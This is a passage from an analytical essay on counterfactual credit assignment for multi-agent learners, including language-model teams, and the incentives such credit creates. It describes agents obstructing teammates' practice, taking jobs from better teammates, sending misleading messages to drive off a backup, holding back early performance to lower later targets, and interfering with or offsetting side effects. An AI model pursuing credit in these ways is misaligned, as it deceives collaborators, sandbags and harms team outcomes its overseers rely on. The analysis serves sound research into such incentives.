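Only the penalty for intercepting depends on x. The gradient with respect to x is +0.01, so A learns to let the practice jobs through.

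Training methods for teams of language models usually work this way. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, one model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning that another, the Solver, uses to answer a maths question. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. This subtraction provably does not bias the Thinker's updates if the Solver's parameters are fixed. But those parameters change over a training run, and the Thinker's record affects how they change.

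The Solver trains on a weighted mix of the joint score and its solo score, and the weight on the solo score falls as the Thinker's average past contribution rises. The weight is 0.5 when that average is zero. With the published settings, it is about 0.27 when the average is one standard deviation and 0.12 when it is two. Training less on the solo score could keep that score low and the Thinker's measured contribution high.

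The Thinker's updates give it little reason to exploit this, because the method rescales each contribution by a running average and compares it with the contributions from other attempts at the same question. If the Solver became weaker in general, the Thinker's contribution would rise on every attempt, and most of the increase would cancel out. The increase would still matter to anyone who used the raw contributions to pay the Thinker or to choose between Thinkers.

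The results also do not suggest that the Solvers grew weaker. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, three trained Solvers working without their Thinkers scored 56.4%, 52.0% and 76.0%. Before training, the corresponding Thinker and Solver pairs had scored 54.0%, 46.2% and 74.4%. A comparison with Solvers trained alone would be a stricter test, because a Solver can improve and still fall short of what it would have learned without a Thinker.

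### When a learner can find it

One way is through a long horizon. If B keeps learning while A is still collecting credit within the same episode, B's parameters are part of the state that A's actions influence. The practice example then works like the tool example, and A can learn through standard reinforcement learning that it benefits from an untrained B. Suppose that keeping B from ever practising means one fewer success at the outset, so that A loses 1 in credit immediately but gains 0.6 on every later task. With a discount factor of γ per task, the later gains are worth 0.6γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.625. A then has an incentive to keep B untrained, although it is hard to learn from noisy results that an action affects credit many tasks later.

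Selection between runs can favour obstruction without such a connection. Suppose a designer trains many versions of A, each with its own copy of B, and some versions happen to obstruct B's practice. After 100 tasks, the obstructive versions, whose B is untrained, have about 70 in credit, and the others, whose B is trained, have about 10. If the designer keeps the versions with the most credit, obstruction spreads even though no gradient favoured it. Ranking the versions by team reward would not have this effect, because the teams do equally well when A is always present, and the obstructive teams do worse if A is sometimes absent.

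This kind of selection works only if B has time to learn before the designer compares the versions, and if the copies inherit the habit. Each version also needs its own B, because a version that held back a shared B would raise its rivals' credit as much as its own.

The most direct way for an agent to weaken its teammates for its own gain is to use a learning method that anticipates their updates. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (Foerster et al., 2018) introduced the best-known such method, LOLA. An ordinary learner calculates how a change in its own parameters would alter its payoff if the other learner stayed the same. A LOLA learner also calculates how the change would alter the other learner's next update, and how that update would affect the LOLA learner's payoff.

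In the practice example, suppose that letting all the practice jobs through would raise B's success rate by 0.06 at its next update. A's credit after that update is

0.9 − 0.01(1 − x) − (b + 0.06x)

The gradient with respect to x is now 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05, so the learner that looks one update ahead intercepts the practice jobs, while the ordinary learner lets them through. Later methods, such as Model-Free Opponent Shaping (Lu et al., 2022), look further ahead. That method treats a series of episodes, during which the other agent learns, as one long game and maximizes the total payoff. Such a learner would count the higher credit from every later task, not just the next one.

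These methods do not inherently favour sabotage. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, pairs of LOLA learners came to cooperate by reciprocating. Foerster and colleagues tested the method in games where each player has its own payoff, so its behaviour under counterfactual credit is predicted from the formula and was not observed in those tests. The prediction also depends on what the learner maximizes. If A looked ahead in the same way but learned from the team reward, and was absent for a fifth of the tasks, it would have an incentive to let the practice jobs through, because B's improvement would raise the team reward when A was absent.

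## How can an agent make the outcome depend on it when it need not?

An agent can raise its credit without weakening its teammates' abilities by becoming pivotal where the team could have done as well or better without relying on it. For example, it can take a job that a teammate would otherwise have done, or get a backup teammate to stay out.

### Taking a job from a better teammate

Suppose there is one job to do, and A decides first whether to take it. The team earns 8 if A does the job and 10 if B does it. B watches A, stands aside if A takes the job, and does the job if A leaves it. A's default is to stand aside.

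| A's action | B's response | Team reward | Credit, frozen counterfactual | Credit, replayed counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the job | Stands aside | 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Stands aside | Does the job | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

The frozen counterfactual removes A but keeps B's recorded action, which was to stand aside. Nobody then does the job, so A gets credit for all 8 points. In the replayed counterfactual, B sees that the job is free, takes it and earns 10 points, so A's credit for taking the job is −2, which matches the team's loss.

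With the frozen counterfactual, A's credit for taking the job equals what A earns, no matter how much B could earn. Even if A could earn only 0.5, it would get more credit by taking the job than by leaving it to B, and the team would lose 9.5.

The baseline condition fails here because B's recorded action already depends on A's. The subtracted term is 0 when A takes the job and 10 when it doesn't. If A takes the job half the time, the average update is 0.25 × (8 − 0) = 2 toward taking it, whereas the team reward would give 0.25 × (8 − 10) = −0.5. So even a single update moves A in the wrong direction, while in the example where A locked away the tool, it had to accumulate credit over several steps.

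A can exploit the frozen counterfactual only because B avoids duplicating A's work. If B did the job regardless and the team kept the better result, A's credit for joining in would be 10 − 10 = 0. The incentive therefore appears once B has learned to avoid duplication, so a credit rule that worked early in training can start to mislead A later.

Some methods use a partly frozen counterfactual. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the teammates' actions fixed for one step, then lets every agent follow its current policy in a learned model of the environment. If B responds to A one step later, the simulation includes that response. But *MAGIC* uses the simulation to measure influence, not credit. It compares what happens to the teammates after the agent's actual action with what would have happened to them after other actions, and gives the agent a bonus that grows with the difference.

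An agent's influence can be large and harmful. Yu and colleagues give the example of two predators chasing prey, one of which forces the other off a good route. They therefore multiply the bonus by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team did better than expected. In the job example, A changes B's future equally by taking the job and by leaving it, but leaving it is better for the team, so it gets the larger bonus. This safeguard is incomplete because all agents share the same multiplier. If a third agent did something very useful at the same moment, A could get a large bonus for interfering with B. The bonus is also never negative, so only the ordinary task reward can penalize harmful influence.

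### When a backup leaves everyone with no credit

If either of two agents would have secured the result alone, both receive a difference reward of zero, and each would gain if the other were absent. The two rovers at the ridge are an example. The same happens in larger groups. Suppose a project is worth 10 and needs two of three possible contributors, A, B and C, and the default action is to stay out.

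| Who contributes | Team reward | A's credit | B's credit | C's credit | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 20 |

If A or B can get C to stay out, A and B each go from 0 credit to 10. C has no reason to resist, since its credit is 0 either way.

The credits don't add up to the team reward in either row. Ben-Gal and Tong note that training signals don't have to, and they prove that when agents' contributions interact, no fixed set of individual numbers can account for the value of every possible group. In this project, each agent alone is worth 0, but any two are worth 10. A adds 0 to an empty group, 10 to a group of one and 0 to a group of two.

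C is a backup, so the team loses from C's departure only if A or B sometimes fails. If each contributor succeeds 90% of the time, the team can expect 9.72 with all three and 8.1 with only two. A's expected credit is 9.72 − 8.1 = 1.62 if C contributes and 8.1 − 0 = 8.1 if C stays out. A therefore gains 6.48 in credit by driving C away, although the team loses 1.62.

A must first drive C away, for example with a misleading message that the project is already fully staffed. An update that scored the message by the team's later reward would discourage it, because the message lowers that reward from 9.72 to 8.1. If A instead adds up its credit over the whole task, it has an incentive to send the message.

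An agent can become pivotal in a way that helps the team, so a rise in its credit isn't always inflation. Suppose the contributors never fail, but each uses up materials worth 1 point. The team then earns 7 with all three and 8 with two, so it benefits when C stays out. A's credit rises from 7 − 8 = −1 to 8 − (−1) = 9, since B working alone would use up materials and produce nothing. The designer can't tell from the rise in A's credit whether A has removed a useful backup or unnecessary work.

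Agents can also become pivotal by acting early. Suppose A and B contribute first, and C contributes only if the project still needs someone. The frozen counterfactual credits A and B with 10 each, because it keeps C out even when A or B is removed. In the replayed counterfactual, C contributes instead, so A and B each get 0. But if the replay begins after A has sent a message that drives C away, C still stays out and A still gets 10 for contributing.

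### Giving credit when several agents could have succeeded

Philosophers and computer scientists have a related problem when they ask who caused an outcome that had more causes than it needed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent. Someone who is not a cause at all gets 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 5–4, each of the five winning votes already matters, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively,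 how people assign responsibility.

In the two-of-three project, A's responsibility is 1/2 if everyone contributes, because one other contributor would have to drop out before the outcome depended on A. If C stays out, A's responsibility is 1. A designer who multiplied responsibility by the team reward would give A 5 if C contributes and 10 if C doesn't. A still gains from C's absence, though less than under the difference reward.

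Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is roughly an agent's expected responsibility given what it knows. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows which, the one with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death, but each has a blame of 1/10. Averaging doesn't remove A's incentive to make C less likely to contribute. If B is certain to contribute and C contributes with probability q, A's expected responsibility is 1 − q/2. Reducing q from 0.9 to 0.1 raises A's expected responsibility from 0.55 to 0.95.

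The definition can also credit an agent for taking a job from someone else. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so a simple counterfactual test would not count it as a cause. Their measure gives Suzy 1/2, because her throw would have mattered if Billy had not thrown, and gives Billy 0.

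When A takes the job from B, A's responsibility depends on what the designer holds fixed. B actually stood aside, so keeping B aside counts as no change. Whether the job gets done then depends entirely on A, so A's responsibility is 1. This is in effect the frozen counterfactual. Chockler and Halpern discuss a refinement that excludes unreasonable contingencies, which could include B ignoring an open job. The designer would then have to imagine that B was unavailable, which counts as one change and reduces A's responsibility to 1/2. Both versions measure responsibility only for the job being done, so neither accounts for the fact that B would have done it better.

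### Averaging over groups

The degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest change that would make the outcome depend on an agent. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 3 together are responsible for an outcome, as are players 2 and 3. All three players get a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper proposes a measure based on the Shapley value that takes every responsible group into account.

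An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. In a vote, the Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which a voter is pivotal. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) describes the Banzhaf index as the chance that a randomly chosen group of the other voters would fail without the voter and succeed with it.

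In the two-of-three project, whoever joins second adds all 10 points. A is second in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 3.33. If C is out, A is second in half of the orders, so its value rises to 5. The table compares the measures in this project and in one where a single contributor is enough, with responsibility and the Banzhaf index multiplied by 10 to put them on the same scale.

| A's credit under each measure | Two of three needed, all contribute | Two of three needed, C stays out | One of two needed, both contribute | One of two needed, B stays out |
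|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Degree of responsibility | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 3.33 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Banzhaf index | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Averaging over groups makes the incentive smaller but doesn't generally remove it. The Banzhaf index seems to remove it in the two-of-three project, but only because two effects cancel. A matters only if B doesn't contribute when C does, and only if B contributes when C doesn't, and each case covers half of the possible groups. In the project that needs only one contributor, A never matters when B contributes and always matters when B doesn't, so A gains from B's absence under every measure in the table.

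Averaging can also reward an agent for joining a project that doesn't need it. Suppose again that each contributor uses up materials worth 1 point, and that B and C are already contributing. The team earns 8 if A stays out and 7 if it joins, so A's difference reward for joining is −1. But its Shapley value for joining is 3.33 − 1 = 2.33, compared with 0 for staying out, because the average includes groups that would have needed A.

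This can mislead a single update, too. Ben-Gal and Tong show that when a designer calculates an agent's contribution by removing agents, only the comparison with all of its teammates present is guaranteed to follow the team's gradient. The Shapley value averages that comparison with others that use smaller groups. All of these comparisons have the guarantee if the designer instead averages over the actions each omitted agent might take under its current policy. In the example, if A joins half the time and the others always contribute, the expected team reward is 7.5. A's credit is then −0.5 for joining and +0.5 for staying out in every comparison, so the Shapley average is also correct.

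*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) uses the Shapley value to train agents over many steps. It values each group by the best the group could achieve from the current state, not by what its members did. If C could still contribute but chose not to, A's Shapley value would stay at 3.33, so A could gain only by damaging C's abilities.

Wang and colleagues also claim that no agent has an incentive to leave the full team under their scheme. They assume that two separate groups can always do at least as well together as apart. The two-of-three project satisfies this assumption, but A and B receive only 6.67 together in the full team and could earn 10 as a pair. The classical result for the Shapley value requires a stronger assumption, that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The project violates it because A adds 10 to a group of one and nothing to a group of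 two.

### The paradox of quarrelling members

Shapley values add up to the value of the whole team, so an agent can also gain a larger share when a teammate's share shrinks. Political scientists found an example in the 1970s called the paradox of quarrelling members, in which two voters score higher on an index of power by refusing to cooperate with each other.

*Analysis of powers in voting systems*, lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, considers a committee in which A has three votes and B and C have two each. A proposal needs five votes, so it passes if A and at least one of the others support it. In the notes' table, the pivotal voter is the one whose arrival brings the total to five or more.

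| Order of joining | Pivotal voter | Still allowed if B and C quarrel? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | Yes |
| A, C, B | C | Yes |
| B, A, C | A | Yes |
| C, A, B | A | Yes |
| B, C, A | A | No |
| C, B, A | A | No |

Before the quarrel, A has 4/6 of the power and B and C have 1/6 each. The quarrel rules out the two orders in which both B and C help to pass the proposal. A is pivotal in two of the four remaining orders, and B and C in one each, so the shares of B and C rise to 1/4 each. On the Banzhaf index, expressed as shares of the total, B and C also rise, from 1/5 to 1/4 each, while A falls from 3/5 to 1/2.

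B's and C's shares rise only because A is pivotal in fewer orders, since neither B nor C has become pivotal in any new order. The version of the Banzhaf index that measures a probability instead of a share stays at 1/4 for both.

Whether B and C benefit from the quarrel therefore depends on what the designer divides. If the designer divides a fixed bonus of 12 according to the Shapley-Shubik index, B's payment rises from 2 to 3. Suppose instead that the team earns 12 only if the proposal passes. If each member independently supports it half the time, the chance of success is 3/8 before the quarrel and 2/8 after it, so the team's expected earnings fall from 4.5 to 3. B's expected payment stays at 0.75 under the Shapley-Shubik index and falls from 0.9 to 0.75 under the Banzhaf shares. B would still have an incentive to quarrel if the designer selected agents by their share of the power.

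Quarrels can also hurt the people involved or a bystander. If a fourth member, D, joins the committee with one vote, D initially has 1/12 of the power. HKUST shows that a quarrel between B and C leaves their shares unchanged at 1/4 but reduces D's to 0, because D was needed only when B and C voted together. Whether a quarrel benefits a member can depend on the index used. In an exercise from HKUST, A has three votes, B has two, and C and D have one each. A quarrel between B and C raises B's share from 1/4 to 2/7 under the Shapley-Shubik index but lowers it from 3/10 to 2/7 under the Banzhaf index.

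Part of the paradox comes from confusing influence with getting one's way. *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) separates a voter's success, the chance that the decision matches their vote, from their decisiveness, the chance that the decision matches their vote and would have changed had they voted differently. In its example with three voters and majority rule, voter 1 starts with a decisiveness of 3/4 and a success rate of 7/8. If voter 2 begins to copy voter 1, voter 1's success rate rises to 1, but its decisiveness falls to 1/4 because voter 2's support often makes voter 1's vote unnecessary. If voter 2 then switches to always opposing voter 1, voter 1's decisiveness returns to 3/4, but its success rate falls to 3/4.

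Counterfactual credit resembles decisiveness, and the team reward resembles success. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that a voter's success never increases when another voter starts to oppose them consistently, but that the first voter's decisiveness can increase. An agent trained on the team reward would therefore benefit from keeping a helpful ally, while an agent that accumulates counterfactual credit could collect more of it without one.

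Replacing one index with another may not solve the problem. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*, distinguish twelve kinds of quarrel and prove that some of them increase a quarreller's power on any proposed measure. They argue that such quarrels give voters an incentive to join a coalition to sabotage it from within. They conclude that it is unreasonable to reject a measure just because these quarrels increase someone's power, since a quarrel can really make a voter more influential.

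## How does the choice of default change what can be exploited?

When an agent adds up its credit, it gains by reaching states where the default would do badly. The default determines which states those are, so changing the default also changes what the agent can exploit.

Suppose A drives the team's only truck. A first picks a road, a choice that earns nothing in itself, and then drives. The team earns 10 points by the valley road and 9 by the cliff road. If A took its hands off the wheel in the valley, the truck would roll to a stop, the cargo would arrive late, and the team would earn 9. On the cliff road, the truck would fall and the team would earn nothing. If A were absent, B would drive and the team would earn 2 points less on either road. The last column assumes that A's policy is always to steer.

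| Road | Team reward | Credit if the default is to let go of the wheel | Credit if the default is B driving | Credit if the default is A's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Cliff | 9 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

When the default is a null action, in which the agent stays in place and does nothing, A gets nine times as much credit on the cliff road, although the team earns less there. A gets this extra credit by going where a moment's idleness would do the most harm, without weakening B or taking a job from it. If the default instead replaces A with B, the cliff road loses that attraction, but A still has no reason to prefer the valley. An update that scores the choice of road by the team's later earnings, as COMA's does, favours the valley.

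### Deleting an agent's message

Designers usually remove an agent from a team of language models by deleting its message from the text the other agents read. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* does this by having the Solver answer without the Thinker's reasoning. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a deletion measures.

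Their Proposition 1 concerns the inputs that later agents receive. Let π(∅ | h) be the probability that the agent would have written an empty message by itself, given the history h. If a later agent reads the message word for word, then

TV ≥ 1 − π(∅ | h)

where TV is the total variation distance between that agent's usual inputs and its inputs after the deletion. This distance is 0 if the two sets of inputs are equally likely in every respect and 1 if they never overlap. An agent that never writes an empty message gives a distance of 1, so after the deletion the later agent always reads something it would not otherwise have seen.

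The proposition also limits how much this can affect the reward. Deleting the agent's message changes the average reward by at most TV times the gap between the best and worst expected rewards that any input to the later agent could lead to. If the later agent ignores the message, the change is zero whatever the gap. More test runs make the estimate of this change more precise, but they don't make the change smaller.

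To see what this does to credit, let Q(a) be the team's expected reward after message a, Q(∅) its expected reward after a deletion, and V the average of Q over the messages the agent might have written. Then

Q(a) − Q(∅) = [Q(a) − V] + [V − Q(∅)]

The first bracket compares the message with the agent's other possible messages. The second bracket is the value of the agent's presence, which is the same for every message at that point.

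Suppose a planner writes a good plan half the time and a poor one otherwise. A solver that reads the plan succeeds 80% of the time with a good plan and 60% with a poor one. The table compares two such solvers. Without a plan, one succeeds 50% of the time and the other only 20%, because the missing plan disrupts it.

| Plan | Success rate | Removal credit, solver copes | Removal credit, solver confused | Credit relative to the planner's average plan |
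|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Poor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

A good plan scores 0.2 more than a poor one in every column, so a single update still favours good plans and the presence value only adds noise. The presence value matters when a designer rewards the planner according to its credit, adds up that credit or compares it with other agents' credit. For plans of the same quality, the planner's average removal credit is 0.2 with the solver that copes without a message and 0.5 with the solver that gets confused. A planner that collected this credit over a long task could gain by getting the solver used to a private notation early on, so that a missing message would later confuse it. It could also gain by speaking more often, since even a poor plan earns positive credit whenever it does better than no message.

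Chen and colleagues call the presence value a bias because they define credit relative to what else the agent might have written. A designer deciding whether to keep the planner would want the presence value, although it would still be distorted if measured by removing the planner's text from the prompt of a solver trained with it. A solver trained without a planner might do much better.

To measure the presence value in practice, they deleted the opening message in a chain of three models on 150 maths questions, where a correct answer earned 1. On 52 questions where the final answer depended strongly on the opening message and different messages led to different success rates, the presence value averaged only +0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20. So deletion helped on some questions about as much as it hurt on others. Sampling noise accounts for part of the 0.20, because each estimate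 came from a limited number of runs. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference (p = 0.92).

### Substituting another message

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the message with others that the same agent could have written. They call their method C3. It samples several alternative messages from the agent's current policy, all for the same history. For each alternative it restores the recorded conversation up to that point, inserts the message and lets the later agents write new responses until the team receives its reward. The credit for alternative j is

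credit_j = Q̂_j − average of Q̂_k over the other alternatives k

where Q̂_j is the average reward over the runs that continued from alternative j. If one plan leads to three correct answers in four runs and another leads to two, their credits are +0.25 and −0.25.

Because this is a replayed counterfactual, the planner can't earn credit by taking over a job that the solver would have done just as well. The solver also always receives a plan, so the credit excludes the presence value. In expectation, the credit equals the last column of the planner's table. It averages to zero over the agent's usual messages, so a planner gains nothing by adding messages of its usual quality.

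The estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, a condition Chen and colleagues describe as the trace being the state. This holds if later agents read only recorded text and the system can restore all of it, but not if agents use files, databases or other tools whose condition the record does not restore. For example, if one alternative message deletes a file that the solver needs, and the file is not restored before the next alternative runs, both fail and receive zero credit, so the message that caused the damage is not penalized. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for systems with such hidden state.

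The researchers tested C3's credit estimates before using them for training. In a two-agent team, C3 ranked four alternatives by running each one four times. This ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 fresh runs of each alternative. Two separate 16-run rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to improve. A neural network that predicted the value of each message reached only 0.29, although it had learned from the same kind of runs.

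C3 had much less signal to measure in longer chains. When Chen and colleagues split the runs in half and ranked the opening messages separately with each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The correlation fell partly because the noise grew, but mostly because the choice of opening message came to matter very little. The variance in the messages' true values fell from 0.077 with two agents to 0.003 with ten. An unbiased credit can therefore be almost no help in telling which message was better.

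A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on the MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% for teams trained on one shared score and 69.3% for teams trained with a predicting network. C3's lead over the shared score was 8.28 points (95% interval 7.48 to 9.08), but the differences on three other maths tests were not statistically significant. Each message was limited to 512 tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 2,048, the untrained team already scored 88.5% and C3 raised that to 89.5%, so much of the larger gain at 512 tokens may have come from learning to finish within the limit. With the 2,048-token limit, C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the predicting network because it reused the earlier part of each conversation.

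Neither training comparison included removal credit, so they don't show whether substitution trains better teams than deletion.

### A removal credit that did worse than a shared reward

Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained a team on removal credit. Three models each described one region of a chest X-ray (left, right or centre), and a fourth combined their descriptions into a report. The reward measured how well the report matched a radiologist's in findings and wording. In the main version, all four models learned from this reward. In the alternative, each regional model learned from this reward minus the reward for a second report, which the fourth model wrote without that region's description.

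The removal version scored lower on all seven measures in both test collections. The table gives the three measures of clinical accuracy.

| Measure | Shared reward, MIMIC-CXR | Removal credit, MIMIC-CXR | Shared reward, IU X-ray | Removal credit, IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.316 | 0.292 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.478 |
| GREEN | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.659 | 0.614 |

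Baba and colleagues suggest that the integrating model is the reason. It had to write the second report from an incomplete set of descriptions, which it never received in normal use. The difference between the two rewards then depends on both how useful the missing description was and how well the integrating model makes up for its absence. If the model reports an undescribed left lung as clear, and the lung is clear, an accurate description of it earns almost no reward.

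They did not test this explanation, and it can't be complete. If the regional models write independently, the report without the left-hand description can't depend on what the left-hand model wrote. The subtracted term then meets the condition for an unbiased update, however badly the integrating model compensates. But that report can add noise because its quality varies from one attempt to the next, and this noise can outweigh the signal when a region's description makes little difference. The experiment is therefore evidence that removal credit can be a poor training signal, but it doesn't show that any regional model learned to inflate its credit.

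### Comparing an agent with its own policy

C3's credit for a message averages to zero over the agent's own policy, and so does credit with the own-policy default, so it is a mistake to sum these credits over time and expect the total to reflect long-run effects. Castellini and colleagues' method, Dr.Reinforce, sums them this way.

At each step t, agent i receives the difference reward

D_t = G(s_t, a_i, a_-i) − Σ_b π_i(b | s_t) · G(s_t, b, a_-i)

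where s_t is the state and π_i(b | s_t) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action b. Dr.Reinforce then scores the action at step t by the difference return

D_t + γ·D_(t+1) + γ²·D_(t+2) + …

with γ as the discount factor. Castellini and colleagues state in their Lemma 1 that this changes nothing on average, because the subtracted terms form an unbiased baseline. If so, the expected update would be the same as for an agent that learns from the team's full return.

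The lemma is easy to check by looking at one later step, k. Hold the state s_k and the other agents' actions fixed. The agent chooses its own action with probabilities π_i, so its average credit at that step is

E[D_k | s_k, a_-i] = Σ_a π_i(a | s_k) · G(s_k, a, a_-i) − Σ_b π_i(b | s_k) · G(s_k, b, a_-i) = 0

The two sums are identical apart from the letter that labels the action. This is true in every state the agent might reach. An action at step t can make good states far more likely, but the average credit in those states is still zero, so

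E[difference return | s_t, a_t] = D_t

where a_t is the joint action at step t. All the later terms drop out. The expected update is that of an agent that treats every step as its last, and the later terms contribute only noise.

Suppose A can prepare for a job, which lowers the team's reward by 1, or skip the preparation, which leaves the reward unchanged. At the next step A works or idles. Working adds 5 to the reward if A has prepared and nothing otherwise. A currently prepares half the time, and once prepared it works 80% of the time.

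| First action | Team reward, step 1 | Average team reward, step 2 | Credit, step 1 | Average credit, step 2 | Average difference return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | −1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Skip | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The row for preparing has a zero because A's credits at step 2 cancel. The team earns 4 on average at that step, so A gets a credit of 5 − 4 = 1 for working and 0 − 4 = −4 for idling, which average to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A learns to work once it has prepared, but it also learns not to prepare. If one parameter controls the choice to prepare, the average update toward preparing is 0.25 × (−0.5 − 0.5) = −0.25. Using the team's total reward instead would make it 0.25 × (3 − 0) = 0.75. COMA, which subtracts only one baseline per decision, would give credits of +1.5 for preparing and −1.5 for skipping.

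The proof of Lemma 1 wrongly treats the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action. That sum includes rewards in later states, which depend partly on the current action. The dependence is not visible in the preprint, which averages only over the current state and actions. In the 2022 journal version, Castellini and colleagues write out the probabilities of the later states, including T(s_(t+1) | a_t, s_t), the probability of the next state given the current joint action. The proof then sums the gradients of the agent's current action probabilities to get zero, but it leaves this factor outside the sum even though the factor changes with the agent's action. The step is valid only if the agent's action does not affect the next state. The journal version keeps the lemma and relies on it to prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy.

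Castellini and colleagues report that their methods can significantly outperform other policy-gradient methods, particularly with many agents. This is compatible with the derivation, because a short-sighted learner can do well wherever actions that bring immediate reward also lead to good states. It may also learn faster because it has less to learn. We can't tell from these results how the method would handle a task that requires a sacrifice first.

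Castellini and colleagues also offer a version for cases where the designer doesn't know the formula for the team reward. A neural network learns to predict the reward, and its predictions supply the subtracted term. They again conclude that the baseline is unbiased, but the later credits now average to the amount by which the network underestimates the reward. If the team earns 4 on average in some state and the network predicts 3, reaching that state brings an average credit of 1. A network that always predicted zero would leave the full return intact, and A would learn to prepare. As the network's predictions improve, the long-run effects disappear from the update.

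The same cancellation protects against hoarding a shared tool. With the own-policy default, A's average credit afterwards is zero whether it locks the tool away or shares it, so locking it away loses A a point that no later credit makes up for. The summed own-policy credit therefore gives A no reason to weaken B, but also no reason to invest in B. A would also accept a point now even if the team lost 5 later as a result.

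In its pure form, this default is useless for paying or selecting agents. An agent's expected credit is zero whatever its policy, so good and bad agents would earn the same on average, and a designer who kept the agents with the highest totals would be selecting for luck.

### Comparing an agent with its own record

A designer can avoid a credit that always averages to zero by comparing the agent with an earlier version of itself, so that an agent that improves earns positive credit. But if the agent knows that early results set the later standard, or its training reflects this, it can gain by starting badly. Economists call this the ratchet effect because a good result raises later targets.

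Suppose an agent can score up to 10 in each of three periods. The target is 5 in the first period and equals the agent's first-period score in the next two. The agent's reward in each period is its score minus the target.

| Scores | Targets | Pay in each period | Total pay | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 5, 10, 10 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 5, 10, 10 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 5, 5 | 10 | 25 |
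| 0, 10, 10 | 5, 0, 0 | −5, 10, 10 | 15 | 20 |

If the first score is x and the agent scores 10 afterwards, its total reward is (x − 5) + 2(10 − x) = 15 − x. Each point the agent holds back lowers its immediate reward by 1 and raises its later reward by 2. With a discount factor of γ per period, the later gain is worth γ + γ², which exceeds the immediate loss when γ is above about 0.62. The incentive to hold back is stronger when the same target applies for more periods.

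Updating the target every period weakens the incentive without restoring the right one. If each target is the previous period's score, the total pay is

(x₁ − 5) + (x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) = x₃ − 5

Every score except the last cancels out of the total. The agent receives a total reward of 5 whether it scores 10 in every period or scores 0, 0 and then 10, so it has no reason to work before the final period unless it discounts later rewards.

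As with B's practice, a learner could find this incentive if it learned from the total over all three periods, but would miss it if it updated from one period at a time. Selection can also favour a slow start. If a designer keeps the agents that improve most on their own early results, an agent that happens to start badly beats one that was good from the beginning.

### Baselines for side effects

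Researchers who try to stop agents from causing unwanted damage face a similar choice. An agent's side effects are changes it makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study methods that give the agent

task reward − β · (difference between the actual state and a baseline state)

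where β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline state plays the part of the default, but here the difference counts against the agent, so the agent gains by making it small.

One option is to compare the world with its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the customer eats the dish, the world can't return to its starting state. With two of the three penalties tested, agents learned to take the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The third penalty didn't cause interference, but only because it was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

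The default can also be the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In a second simulation, a vase moves along the belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the default world, so an intact vase counts as a difference. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

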